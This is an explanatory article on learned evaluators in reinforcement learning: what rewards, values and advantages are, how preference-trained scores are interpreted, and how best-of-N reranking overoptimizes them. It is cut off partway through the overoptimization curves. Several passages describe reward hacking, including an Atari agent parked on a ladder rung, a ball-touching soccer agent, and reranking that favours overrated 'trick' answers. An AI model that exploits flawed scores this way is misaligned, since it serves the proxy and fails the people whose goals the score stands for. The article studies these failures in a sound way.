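# Matching the optimization procedure to what a learned evaluator represents

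## Rewards, values and advantages, and the ways to use a score

A learned evaluator is a model that gives a numerical score to something another system has done or might do next. It may score a single move in a game, a half-finished proof or a chatbot's complete answer. Engineers train evaluators because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A program may then use the score to choose between moves or discard weak drafts, or a model may train on it.

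Evaluators differ in what their scores estimate. An 8 from one evaluator may estimate the points a move earns immediately, while an 8 from another may estimate the final total. Even when both estimates are perfectly accurate, an optimization procedure that works well with one can go badly wrong with the other. Most of the theory on this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to make a series of decisions from rewards.

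### Terms, and a corridor to try them on

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the basic terms in its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent, which makes the decisions, interacts with an environment, which is everything else, over a series of time steps. The state $s_t$ describes the situation at step $t$, including everything about the past that matters for the future. The action $a_t$ is what the agent does at that step. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T$, from a starting state to a terminal state, where the run ends. One game of chess is an episode, and so is one trip through a maze. Whoever sets up the problem decides what counts as a step. For a language model, a step can be a token (a word or a piece of one), a line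 of reasoning or a whole reply.

In a small example, a corridor has two cells and a goal just past the second. The agent starts in cell 1, and in each cell it can go forward or idle. Every step gives a reward of -1, and the step that reaches the goal gives an additional 10 and ends the episode.

The reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ is the score that the agent earns at one step. In the corridor it is −1 for every step except the one from cell 2 into the goal, which earns −1 + 10 = 9. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward:

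$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as the same reward now. The corridor has no discount ($\gamma = 1$), so an agent that walks straight to the goal gets a return of −1 + 9 = 8.

The choice of discount can change which behaviour is best. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a column of three cells where the only reward is a 1 for stepping off the bottom into the goal. With $\gamma = 1$, going up from the middle cell is as good as going down, because the detour still reaches the goal and earns the same 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct way is worth 0.9 and the detour about 0.73, so the agent goes down. In the corridor, the step cost makes the direct way better.

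A discount also sets a rough horizon, the number of future steps whose scores the optimizer takes into account. By Murphy's rule of thumb, $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ suits an agent that expects to last about $T$ steps, so 0.99 suits one that expects to last about 100. At $\gamma = 0$ the horizon is one step, so the agent chooses each action only for its immediate score. This myopic optimization does no harm where actions affect only the immediate reward, but elsewhere, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, it can reduce the agent's access to later rewards.

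The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The Q-value is the expected return of an agent that takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

The advantage is the difference between them, or how much better the action is than what the policy would get from that state:

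$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

A star marks the values of an optimal policy. In the corridor, they are easiest to compute backwards from the goal. Going forward from cell 2 earns 9 and ends the episode, so $V^*$ is 9 there. Going forward from cell 1 earns −1 and leads to cell 2, so $V^*$ is −1 + 9 = 8. Idling earns −1 and leaves the agent in the same cell, so its $Q^*$ is 1 less than that cell's $V^*$.

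| Cell | Action | Reward | V* of the cell | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | −1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | idle | −1 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 2 | forward | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | idle | −1 | 9 | 8 | −1 |

No entry in the last column can be above 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains that the optimal advantage measures how much an action reduces the expected return compared with optimal play, and that the best action in any state does not reduce it.

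If the agent follows a worse policy, tossing a coin in each cell to decide between going forward and idling, the two cells are worth 6 and 8 instead of 8 and 9. Going forward has a Q-value of 7 in cell 1 and 9 in cell 2, so its advantage is +1 in both cells, while the advantage of idling is −1. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, the advantages average to zero, as they do for any policy. An evaluator that learned its values from this agent's episodes could therefore be exactly right about them and still put cell 1 two points below what a competent agent would get from it.

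### What a program can do with a score

Write $f$ for the evaluator's score. The main uses differ in what they maximize and over how many steps.

| Use | What the procedure maximizes | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one action | $f(s,a)$ over the actions open in the current state | one |
| Reranking finished answers | $f(x, y_i)$ over $N$ complete answers $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ to a prompt $x$ | one choice, though each answer may contain many steps |
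| Shaping a reward | the sum of $r_t$ plus a bonus computed from $f$ | the whole episode |
| Training on summed scores | the sum of $f(s_t, a_t)$, with $f$ in place of the reward | the whole episode |
| Searching or planning | the score of partial paths, or the rewards along a path plus the score of the state at its end | from two steps up to the whole episode |

Picking the action with the highest score is short-sighted if the score is a reward, but optimal if the score is $Q^*$. As *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains, $Q^*$ already includes the best return available after each action, so the highest-scoring action is also the best in the long run. An agent can also use $V^*$, but it then has to know where each action leads, so that it can look one step ahead and compare $r + \gamma V^*(s')$ across the possible next states $s'$.

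Training can have a horizon of one too. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of several early chat models, including ChatGPT, treated every reply as a separate problem, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0 across the turns of a conversation. Within each reply, the model still made a long series of decisions, one per token, with no reward until the last. The length of the horizon therefore depends on whether a step is a turn or a token.

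Reranking does not change the base policy, which proposes the candidates. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method is simple, needs no extra training, and works with almost any model. A larger $N$ makes the pool more likely to contain a strong answer, but also a poor answer that the evaluator overrates, so a flawed evaluator can do more damage as $N$ grows.

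Shaping keeps the true reward and adds a bonus for progress, because a reward that comes only at the end of a long episode gives a learner little information. The bonus can change which policy is best. In Murphy's example, a soccer agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping uses a form of bonus that doesn't change which policy is best. Training on summed scores goes further and replaces the true reward with the evaluator's output $f$. The learning algorithm runs many episodes, adds up $f$ along each, and changes the policy to raise the total.

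In a search, the scores determine which continuations the program explores. Chess programs have long done this by looking several moves ahead and applying an evaluation function to the positions at the end. For language models, *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compares beam search with best-of-N, using the same process reward model (an evaluator that scores each step of a piece of reasoning) in both. In best-of-N, the language model writes $N$ full solutions before any scoring happens. In beam search, the model extends a few partial solutions by a step, the evaluator scores them, and the program drops the weak ones before the next step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats both as ways to use more computation on a question while the policy stays fixed. That grouping is fair in terms of computation but less natural in terms of the evaluator's task,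 because scoring a finished solution is different from predicting how an unfinished one will turn out.

### Right numbers, wrong use

Suppose an evaluator has learned the reward column of the corridor table exactly, and a program uses it to pick one action at a time. This works in cell 2, since 9 is higher than −1. In cell 1 both actions score −1, so the program can't tell from the scores that it should go forward. If it breaks the tie at random, it idles once on average before it leaves, for an expected return of 7 instead of 8. If it always breaks ties in favour of idling, it never leaves. The two actions tie only because idling happens to have a reward of −1; if that reward were 0, the program would choose to idle in cell 1 and stay there for a return of 0. The evaluator is correct in all these cases. The program fails because it compares immediate rewards instead of their sums over time.

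If the program uses the $Q^*$ column, picking the highest score sends the agent forward from both cells, which is optimal. But if an engineer mistakes these scores for rewards and trains a policy to maximize their sum, walking straight to the goal collects only 8 + 9 = 17. Each idle step in cell 2 adds 8, so an agent that idles there $k$ times before finishing collects $17 + 8k$, while its true return is $8 - k$. Because the sum grows with $k$, an agent that maximizes it never reaches the goal.

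The extra 8 comes from counting the goal reward repeatedly. The $Q^*$ of idling in cell 2 consists of −1 for the idle step, −1 for the step into the goal and 10 for reaching it. Each idle step adds the 10 to the sum again, although the agent has not collected it.

Limiting the episode length or discounting the summed scores does little to fix this. With a limit of ten steps per episode, the best plan by summed $Q^*$ is to go forward once, idle eight times and step into the goal at the last moment, which scores 81 but has a true return of 0. Discounting helps only if it is drastic, because idling once and then finishing scores $8 + 9\gamma$, which is more than the 9 for finishing at once whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/9. Shortening the horizon works only if it is cut to a single step, and then the program is just picking the highest $Q^*$ again.

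The same failure can occur without endless idling. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that using a Q-function as the reward can produce a suboptimal policy even when episodes have a fixed length and the agent can never return to an earlier state. They also prove that the optimal policy remains optimal when the reward is the advantage function of any policy. In a two-step example of the Q-function's failure, one route gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and another gives 0 and then 0.9. The first route is better, with a total of 1 against 0.9. But its $Q^*$ scores are 1 and 0, which sum to 1, while the second route's are 0.9 and 0.9, which sum to 1.8. Summing $Q^*$ counts a late reward more often than an early one, so it favours routes that delay reward.

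The score does not have to be a pure value for this to matter. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider a learned reward $\hat r$ that mixes the two quantities. Up to scale and a constant,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V^*$$

where $\beta$ is what they call the degree of conflation. Their example has three states and runs for ever, so the average reward per step takes the place of the return. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. When it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and arrives at a stepping stone with reward −1. From there it can stay put or go on to a goal with reward $M$, which leads back to the common state.

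If $M = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1, then going round the circuit averages about 1.03 per step by the learned reward, and sitting on the stepping stone averages 5. By the true reward, the circuit averages 0.97 and sitting on the stepping stone averages −1, the worst result any policy can have. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ lead to this outcome.

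Marklund and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the environment: the agent cannot visit the high-reward state often, and it can linger in a state with high value and poor reward. The corridor has both. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and how far it generalizes is an open question, but trained agents have behaved in a very similar way. In a 2018 experiment, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top rung, a promising place to be, and the agent climbed there and stayed. Marklund and colleagues distinguish this from the failure in another of the games, *Private Eye*, where the learned reward was apparently high for almost catching a suspect, and the agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and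 missed. That fault seems to lie in the score itself, so no change of procedure would fix it.

A learned evaluator outputs a number without a label like the column headings in the corridor table, so someone has to work out from the evaluator's training which column the number belongs to. They then have to determine which procedure, over how many steps, turns that quantity into good behaviour, and how strongly the procedure can optimize the score before errors in the score dominate the result.

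## What the training data make a score stand for

Developers use the name "reward model" for many kinds of evaluator, including some whose scores are not rewards. The label that an evaluator learned to predict is a better guide to what its score means. Suppose the label is either 1 or 0, and for inputs of a certain kind it is 1 with probability $p$. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to the label that occurred. An evaluator that outputs $f$ for these inputs has an average loss of

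$$-p\log f - (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

which is lowest at $f = p$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, then, the score is the average label for inputs of that kind. What remains is to find out what the label recorded, and who or what produced it.

### Labels for correctness

An outcome verifier is trained on finished answers, each labelled 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its score estimates the probability that an answer is correct. A solution to a maths problem is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.7 reflects only the verifier's uncertainty.

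If the verifier also learns to score unfinished solutions, the same labels make its score stand for a different quantity. The label of a half-written solution depends on what the model wrote next, so its average label is the share of continuations that ended correctly. This share is the value $V$ of the half-written solution under the policy that wrote the training data, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

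Process reward models score individual steps, and their labels come from two main sources. The first is people who read each solution and mark its steps as correct or incorrect. The score then estimates the probability that a labeller would accept the step, given the steps before it. A true but useless step, such as restating the problem, should therefore score high. If labellers stop at the first mistake, each score is conditional on the earlier steps being marked correct, so multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole solution contains no marked error. Neither the step scores nor their product estimates how likely a half-finished solution is to succeed.

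The second source is Monte Carlo rollouts. A program has a language model finish a partial solution $K$ times and counts how many attempts reach the known answer. The share of successes estimates $V^\mu$, where $\mu$ is the model that did the rollouts, so the same step scores higher when a stronger model does them. Rollout scores can be higher or lower than human labels. A person gives an arithmetic slip a 0, but rollouts give it a high score if the model usually corrects it. Rollouts can also give a low score to a sound first step, which a person would label 1, because the model can't carry out the rest of the method.

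The labelling rule also affects what the score estimates. If the program gives a step the label 1 whenever at least one of the $K$ attempts succeeds, the score estimates $1-(1-p)^K$ instead of the success rate $p$. With eight attempts, a step with a success rate of 20% scores 0.83 and one with 50% scores 0.996, so a difference of 0.30 in success rate shrinks to about 0.16 in score. If the label is the success rate after the step minus the rate before it, the score estimates an advantage, because adding a step to a text has only one possible result and earns no reward by itself.

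### Preferences between whole answers

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers to a prompt $x$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

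The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 means 50%, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training pulls the predicted probability towards the share of people who actually chose $y_1$, so at the optimum

$$f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2) = \log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)}$$

The gap between two scores measures how consistently people choose one answer over the other. If nine in ten people prefer an answer, the gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.2, whether they prefer it for its tidier layout or because the other answer contains a dangerous mistake. The gap measures a difference in quality only if people choose less consistently when the answers are closer in quality, and in exactly the way the logistic curve describes.

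The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change its result. Training never compares answers to different prompts, so the scores for each prompt can be shifted by a different amount. A score of 6 on one prompt therefore need not indicate a better answer than a score of 4 on another.

### What people compare in a segment

In robotics and games, people often compare segments, which are short clips of behaviour that may stop long before the episode ends. The formula stays the same, except that a segment's score is the sum of some function $g$ over its steps. Knox et al. (2023) point out that the same training procedure can fit different quantities as $g$, depending on how people choose between segments.

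Most work assumes that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that they compare regret, which is how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best ones. Regret is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed, so for segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the two accounts are

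$$P_{\text{return}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r_t - \sum_{\sigma_2} r_t\Big)$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The main example compares two segments, each two steps long, from a task with a reward of −1 per step, so both have a partial return of −2. One contains only optimal moves and has a regret of 0, while the other contains only bad moves and has a regret of 4. People should split evenly if their preferences follow partial return, but about 98% should prefer the optimal moves if their preferences follow regret. The two accounts can also favour opposite segments. In one clip a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it, and in another a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because only the second includes a penalty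 for damage, but the second has the lower regret.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, offer a third account, the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the future return that the person expects from the segment's last state. For segments of a single step in the corridor, and a person who expects optimal play, the three accounts correspond exactly to the columns for reward, $Q^*$ and $A^*$. They make different predictions about which segment people choose:

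| Choice between two steps | Partial return | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from cell 1, or idle in cell 1 | 50% | 73% for forward | 73% for forward |
| Forward from cell 1, or idle in cell 2 | 50% | 50% | 73% for forward |
| Idle in cell 2, or idle in cell 1 | 50% | 73% for cell 2 | 50% |

If people choose between these single steps by bootstrapped return, the fitted function is $Q^*$. A developer who assumes partial return will call the function a reward whichever rule people use. Marklund and colleagues use the bootstrapped-return rule, with $V^*$ as the expected future return, and this rule is one explanation of how value gets mixed into a learned reward.

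To test their proposal, Knox and colleagues recruited people online in 2022 and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Each step cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average cross-entropy of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the vehicle's position more. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, although with large training sets both models always led to near-optimal driving.

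This is decent evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a segment, but the gap in fit is modest and the data come from one small game. The game's moves were also deterministic, which makes regret equal to the value of the starting state minus the bootstrapped return. The experiment is therefore little evidence that people judge decisions rather than prospects. The two judgments can differ when outcomes depend on chance. For example, buying a lottery ticket is probably a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

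Later experiments suggest that what people's preferences represent depends partly on how developers ask for them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, again found that people without special instruction leaned towards regret. Showing people each segment's partial return or regret, or teaching them to calculate it, moved their choices towards that measure. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also moved choices significantly towards partial return, though each group had only nine people. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant change, perhaps because people were already close to the regret model.

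People's beliefs about the agent also matter. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to choose between clips of fast and cautious driving, all of it legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well and another watched it crash. The group that had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more ($p = 0.015$, with 46 people per group), though the effect was small and a third group that saw neither video did not differ significantly from either. An advantage learned from such choices may be relative to the policy that people imagine the car will follow, $A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}$, instead of the optimal policy. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) draws a related distinction between the optimal advantage, $Q^* - V^*$, and $Q^\pi - V^*$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the segment.

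This dispute mostly disappears when people compare whole answers to a single prompt. If two segments start in the same state and run to the end, and actions have deterministic outcomes, each segment's negated regret is its partial return minus $V^*$ of the starting state. That term is the same for both segments, so it cancels in the comparison. The dispute still matters when people judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge partial reasoning by where they expect it to lead and by what better choices could have achieved.

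### The score inside a preference-trained model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate evaluator. The trained model still contains a score, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls an implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the model before this training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to it. The formula comes from a standard result. If a policy maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model, it takes the form

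$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the implicit reward of this policy is $r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. For whole answers, DPO's score therefore estimates the same thing as a Bradley–Terry evaluator, a reward up to a constant for each prompt.

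The log-ratio also splits into one term per token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that at the optimum each term is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $s'$ is the text with token $a$ added. This is an optimal advantage, but "optimal" takes the cost of leaving the reference model into account. If the only reward comes at the end of the answer, $V^*(s)$ equals $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, averaged over the ways the reference model might continue. Suppose half of those continuations earn 1 and half earn 0. Then $V^*$ is 0.51 for $\beta = 10$, 0.62 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.93 for $\beta = 0.1$. It moves from the reference model's average result towards its best one as $\beta$ shrinks.

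Rafailov and colleagues also interpret the model's logits, the raw numbers from which it computes token probabilities, as a Q-function. They prove that the logits of any language model are an optimal Q-function for some reward function, so this interpretation alone is no evidence that the reward is sensible. Adding the same number to every logit at one position also changes the supposed Q-values without changing the probabilities, so the values can be compared between tokens at the same position but not between positions. To show that the token scores are informative, they altered a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The altered words stood out in the trained model's scores. This is encouraging, but it is only an illustration and doesn't measure how often the scores find errors.

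*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) derives a similar score from the regret account. It replaces the advantage in the regret formula with the policy's log-probability, so the policy can learn directly from preferences between segments.

### What more data cannot settle

Several reward functions may fit the same data perfectly, however much data there is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call the reward partially identifiable when this happens. They describe each data source by the set of reward functions that can't be distinguished using its data. The ambiguity doesn't matter for a particular use of the reward if every function in the set gives the same result.

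In the corridor, suppose people compare only whole episodes that start in cell 1. The advantages over such an episode always sum to its return minus 8, so the reward column and the advantage column predict the same choices. Training on summed scores leads the agent to the goal with either column. Picking one action at a time works only with the advantage column, because the reward column gives a tie in cell 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, logistic comparisons of whole episodes cannot distinguish a reward from the same reward plus potential-based shaping, if the potential is equal in all starting states. These comparisons also cannot determine the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach.

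Comparing equally long segments by partial return leaves a different ambiguity in the reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every step raises both totals equally, so it changes no prediction. It also leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length, but it can change that policy if their lengths vary. In the corridor, adding 2 per step changes the reward for idling from −1 to 1, and the agent then does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments. They prove that unlimited preferences based on regret would identify the optimal policies, because such a shift changes which decisions count as good and therefore changes the preferences.

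Scale matters in some uses too. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doubles the reward's weight against anything else in the objective, such as DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. If people never make mistakes, their choices show only how they order the outcomes. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning $w$ and losing 10. Whether $w$ is 9 or 11, people prefer winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing. An evaluator that mistakes one value of $w$ for the other will still rank these outcomes correctly, but it will be wrong about whether to gamble. If people do make mistakes, how often they make them can also show the size of the differences, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed curve.

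An ambiguity can also become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the true rewards are 0 for A and 10 for B. A learned reward that swaps these values has the same average, 5, and therefore the same Q-values. If A's probability rises to 90% after deployment, the true average falls to 1, while the average under the learned reward rises to 9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward inferred from Q-values, or from anything computed from them, can take any expected value for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action.

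The table lists what each evaluator estimates if training succeeds and its assumptions hold.

| Evaluator | Training target | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier, finished answers | Whether the answer is correct | Probability that the answer is correct |
| Outcome verifier, partial answers | Whether the eventual answer was correct | $V$ of the policy that wrote the data |
| Process reward model, human labels | Whether a person marked the step correct | Probability that a labeller accepts the step |
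| Process reward model, rollouts | Share of rollouts that succeed | $V$ of the policy that did the rollouts |
| Process reward model, rollouts with all-or-nothing labels | Whether any of $K$ rollouts succeeds | Probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts |
| Bradley–Terry model, whole answers | Which answer people prefer | Reward of the whole answer, up to a constant per prompt |
| Bradley–Terry model, segments judged by partial return | Which segment people prefer | Reward per step, up to a constant if segments are equally long |
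| Bradley–Terry model, segments judged by regret | Which segment people prefer | Advantage under optimal play, or under the policy people imagine |
| DPO log-ratio, whole answer | Which answer people prefer | Reward of the whole answer, up to a constant per prompt |
| DPO log-ratio, one token | Which answer people prefer | Optimal advantage, allowing for the cost of leaving the reference model |

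## Reranking complete answers

Reranking makes one choice, among $N$ complete answers from the base policy. If the episode ends with the answer, the answer's Q-value equals its reward, and its advantage is that reward minus the value of the prompt, which is the same for all candidates. Ranking by any of the three therefore selects the same answer, so it doesn't matter which one the evaluator has learned. It matters only if the conversation continues, because the reply that people like best now may not lead to the best conversation.

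The choice also depends only on the order of the scores. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that an answer from the base policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no two answers have the same score, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

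$$F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

because all $N$ candidates must score no higher than $y$, and at least one of them must be $y$ itself. Doubling every score, or passing it through a logistic curve, changes neither $F$ nor $F^-$. An evaluator whose numbers are far off but whose order is perfect would be ideal for reranking, and a larger $N$ could only help. Real evaluators get some of the order wrong, and a larger pool gives those mistakes more chances to affect the choice.

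### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, independent of the others:

$$f_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The error of an answer picked at random averages zero. The winner's error does not, because a lucky error helps an answer to win. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner is simply the one with the largest error. To find out how large that is on average, take any $t > 0$:

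$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max_i \varepsilon_i}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big] = N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of $N$ positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \le \frac{\log N}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

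The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log N}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. This bound is somewhat too high for small pools (1.67, compared with a true average of 1.03, for $N = 4$ and $\sigma = 1$), but its ratio to the true average approaches 1 as $N$ grows.

In practice the candidates also differ in quality. The table assumes that quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the errors have the same standard deviation.

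| N | Largest error, if all candidates are equally good | Winner's score, if quality varies | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 4.59 | 2.30 |

Half of each winning score is error, because quality and error have equal variance here. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when quality and error are normally distributed, the share of the score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. A developer who treats the winner's score as an estimate of its quality will be too optimistic, and more so with a larger pool. The last column still rises, because this kind of error reduces the benefit of selection but never makes a larger pool worse than a smaller one.

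Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, reach a gloomier result from the same Gaussian noise. They assume one correct candidate and $n-1$ wrong ones, with a quality gap of $\Delta$, and derive a largest useful pool of

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

which is about 8 if the gap is twice the noise and about 91 if it is three times the noise. Beyond that size, the best wrong candidate's expected score is higher than the correct candidate's. But the assumption that there is only one correct candidate, however large the pool, does much of the work, because every additional candidate is then a wrong one. Dalal and colleagues call it the hardest case and treat $\hat n$ as a cautious limit. Even past the limit, the correct candidate is still more likely to win than any particular wrong one. If every draw has the same chance of being correct, a larger pool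 also contains more correct answers, and the accuracy of the choice keeps rising. The formula is more useful in beam search, where the program may have only a few good paths to lose.

### Faults that candidates share

The evaluator errors that make quality fall are usually systematic rather than independent noise. Some recur whenever an answer has a certain feature, such as great length or a confident tone. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) points out that an error that is the same for all candidates is harmless, because it doesn't change which one is chosen. The harmful errors are large for a few candidates and small for the rest.

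Suppose one answer in 200 uses a trick that the evaluator overrates so much that answers using it beat all others. These answers have a true quality of −3, while the other answers are as in the table. The chance that a pool contains a trick answer is 2% for $N = 4$, 27% for $N = 64$, and 99% for $N = 1{,}024$. The winner's average quality is 0.65 for $N = 4$, peaks at 0.92 for $N = 16$, and falls to 0.38 for $N = 64$ and −2.97 for $N = 1{,}024$. The evaluator is no worse at $N = 1{,}024$ than at $N = 16$, and a test on a hundred random answers would probably not include the trick.

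### How far best-of-N moves from the base policy

To compare different amounts of selection, researchers usually measure how far the resulting policy has moved from the base policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over answers from the new policy $\pi$, where $\pi_0$ is the base policy. For best-of-N it has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by score and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be the position of an answer in that ranking. The base policy's draws are spread evenly over $u$. The largest of $N$ such draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/N$, so

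$$\text{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The distance is 0.64 for $N = 4$, 3.17 for $N = 64$ and 5.93 for $N = 1{,}024$. Going from 64 candidates to 1,024 takes sixteen times the computation but less than doubles the distance.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which papers often state as exact, is only an upper bound, because its derivation ignores the possibility of drawing the same answer twice. If the base policy can give only two answers, each half the time, the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as more answers are drawn. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that repeats are rare, as with long text, but it can be badly wrong for multiple-choice questions.

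### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in language models. Measuring true quality with people would have been too expensive, so they used a large evaluator with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a substitute for them. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized answers against each small evaluator and recorded the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance from the base policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

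$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

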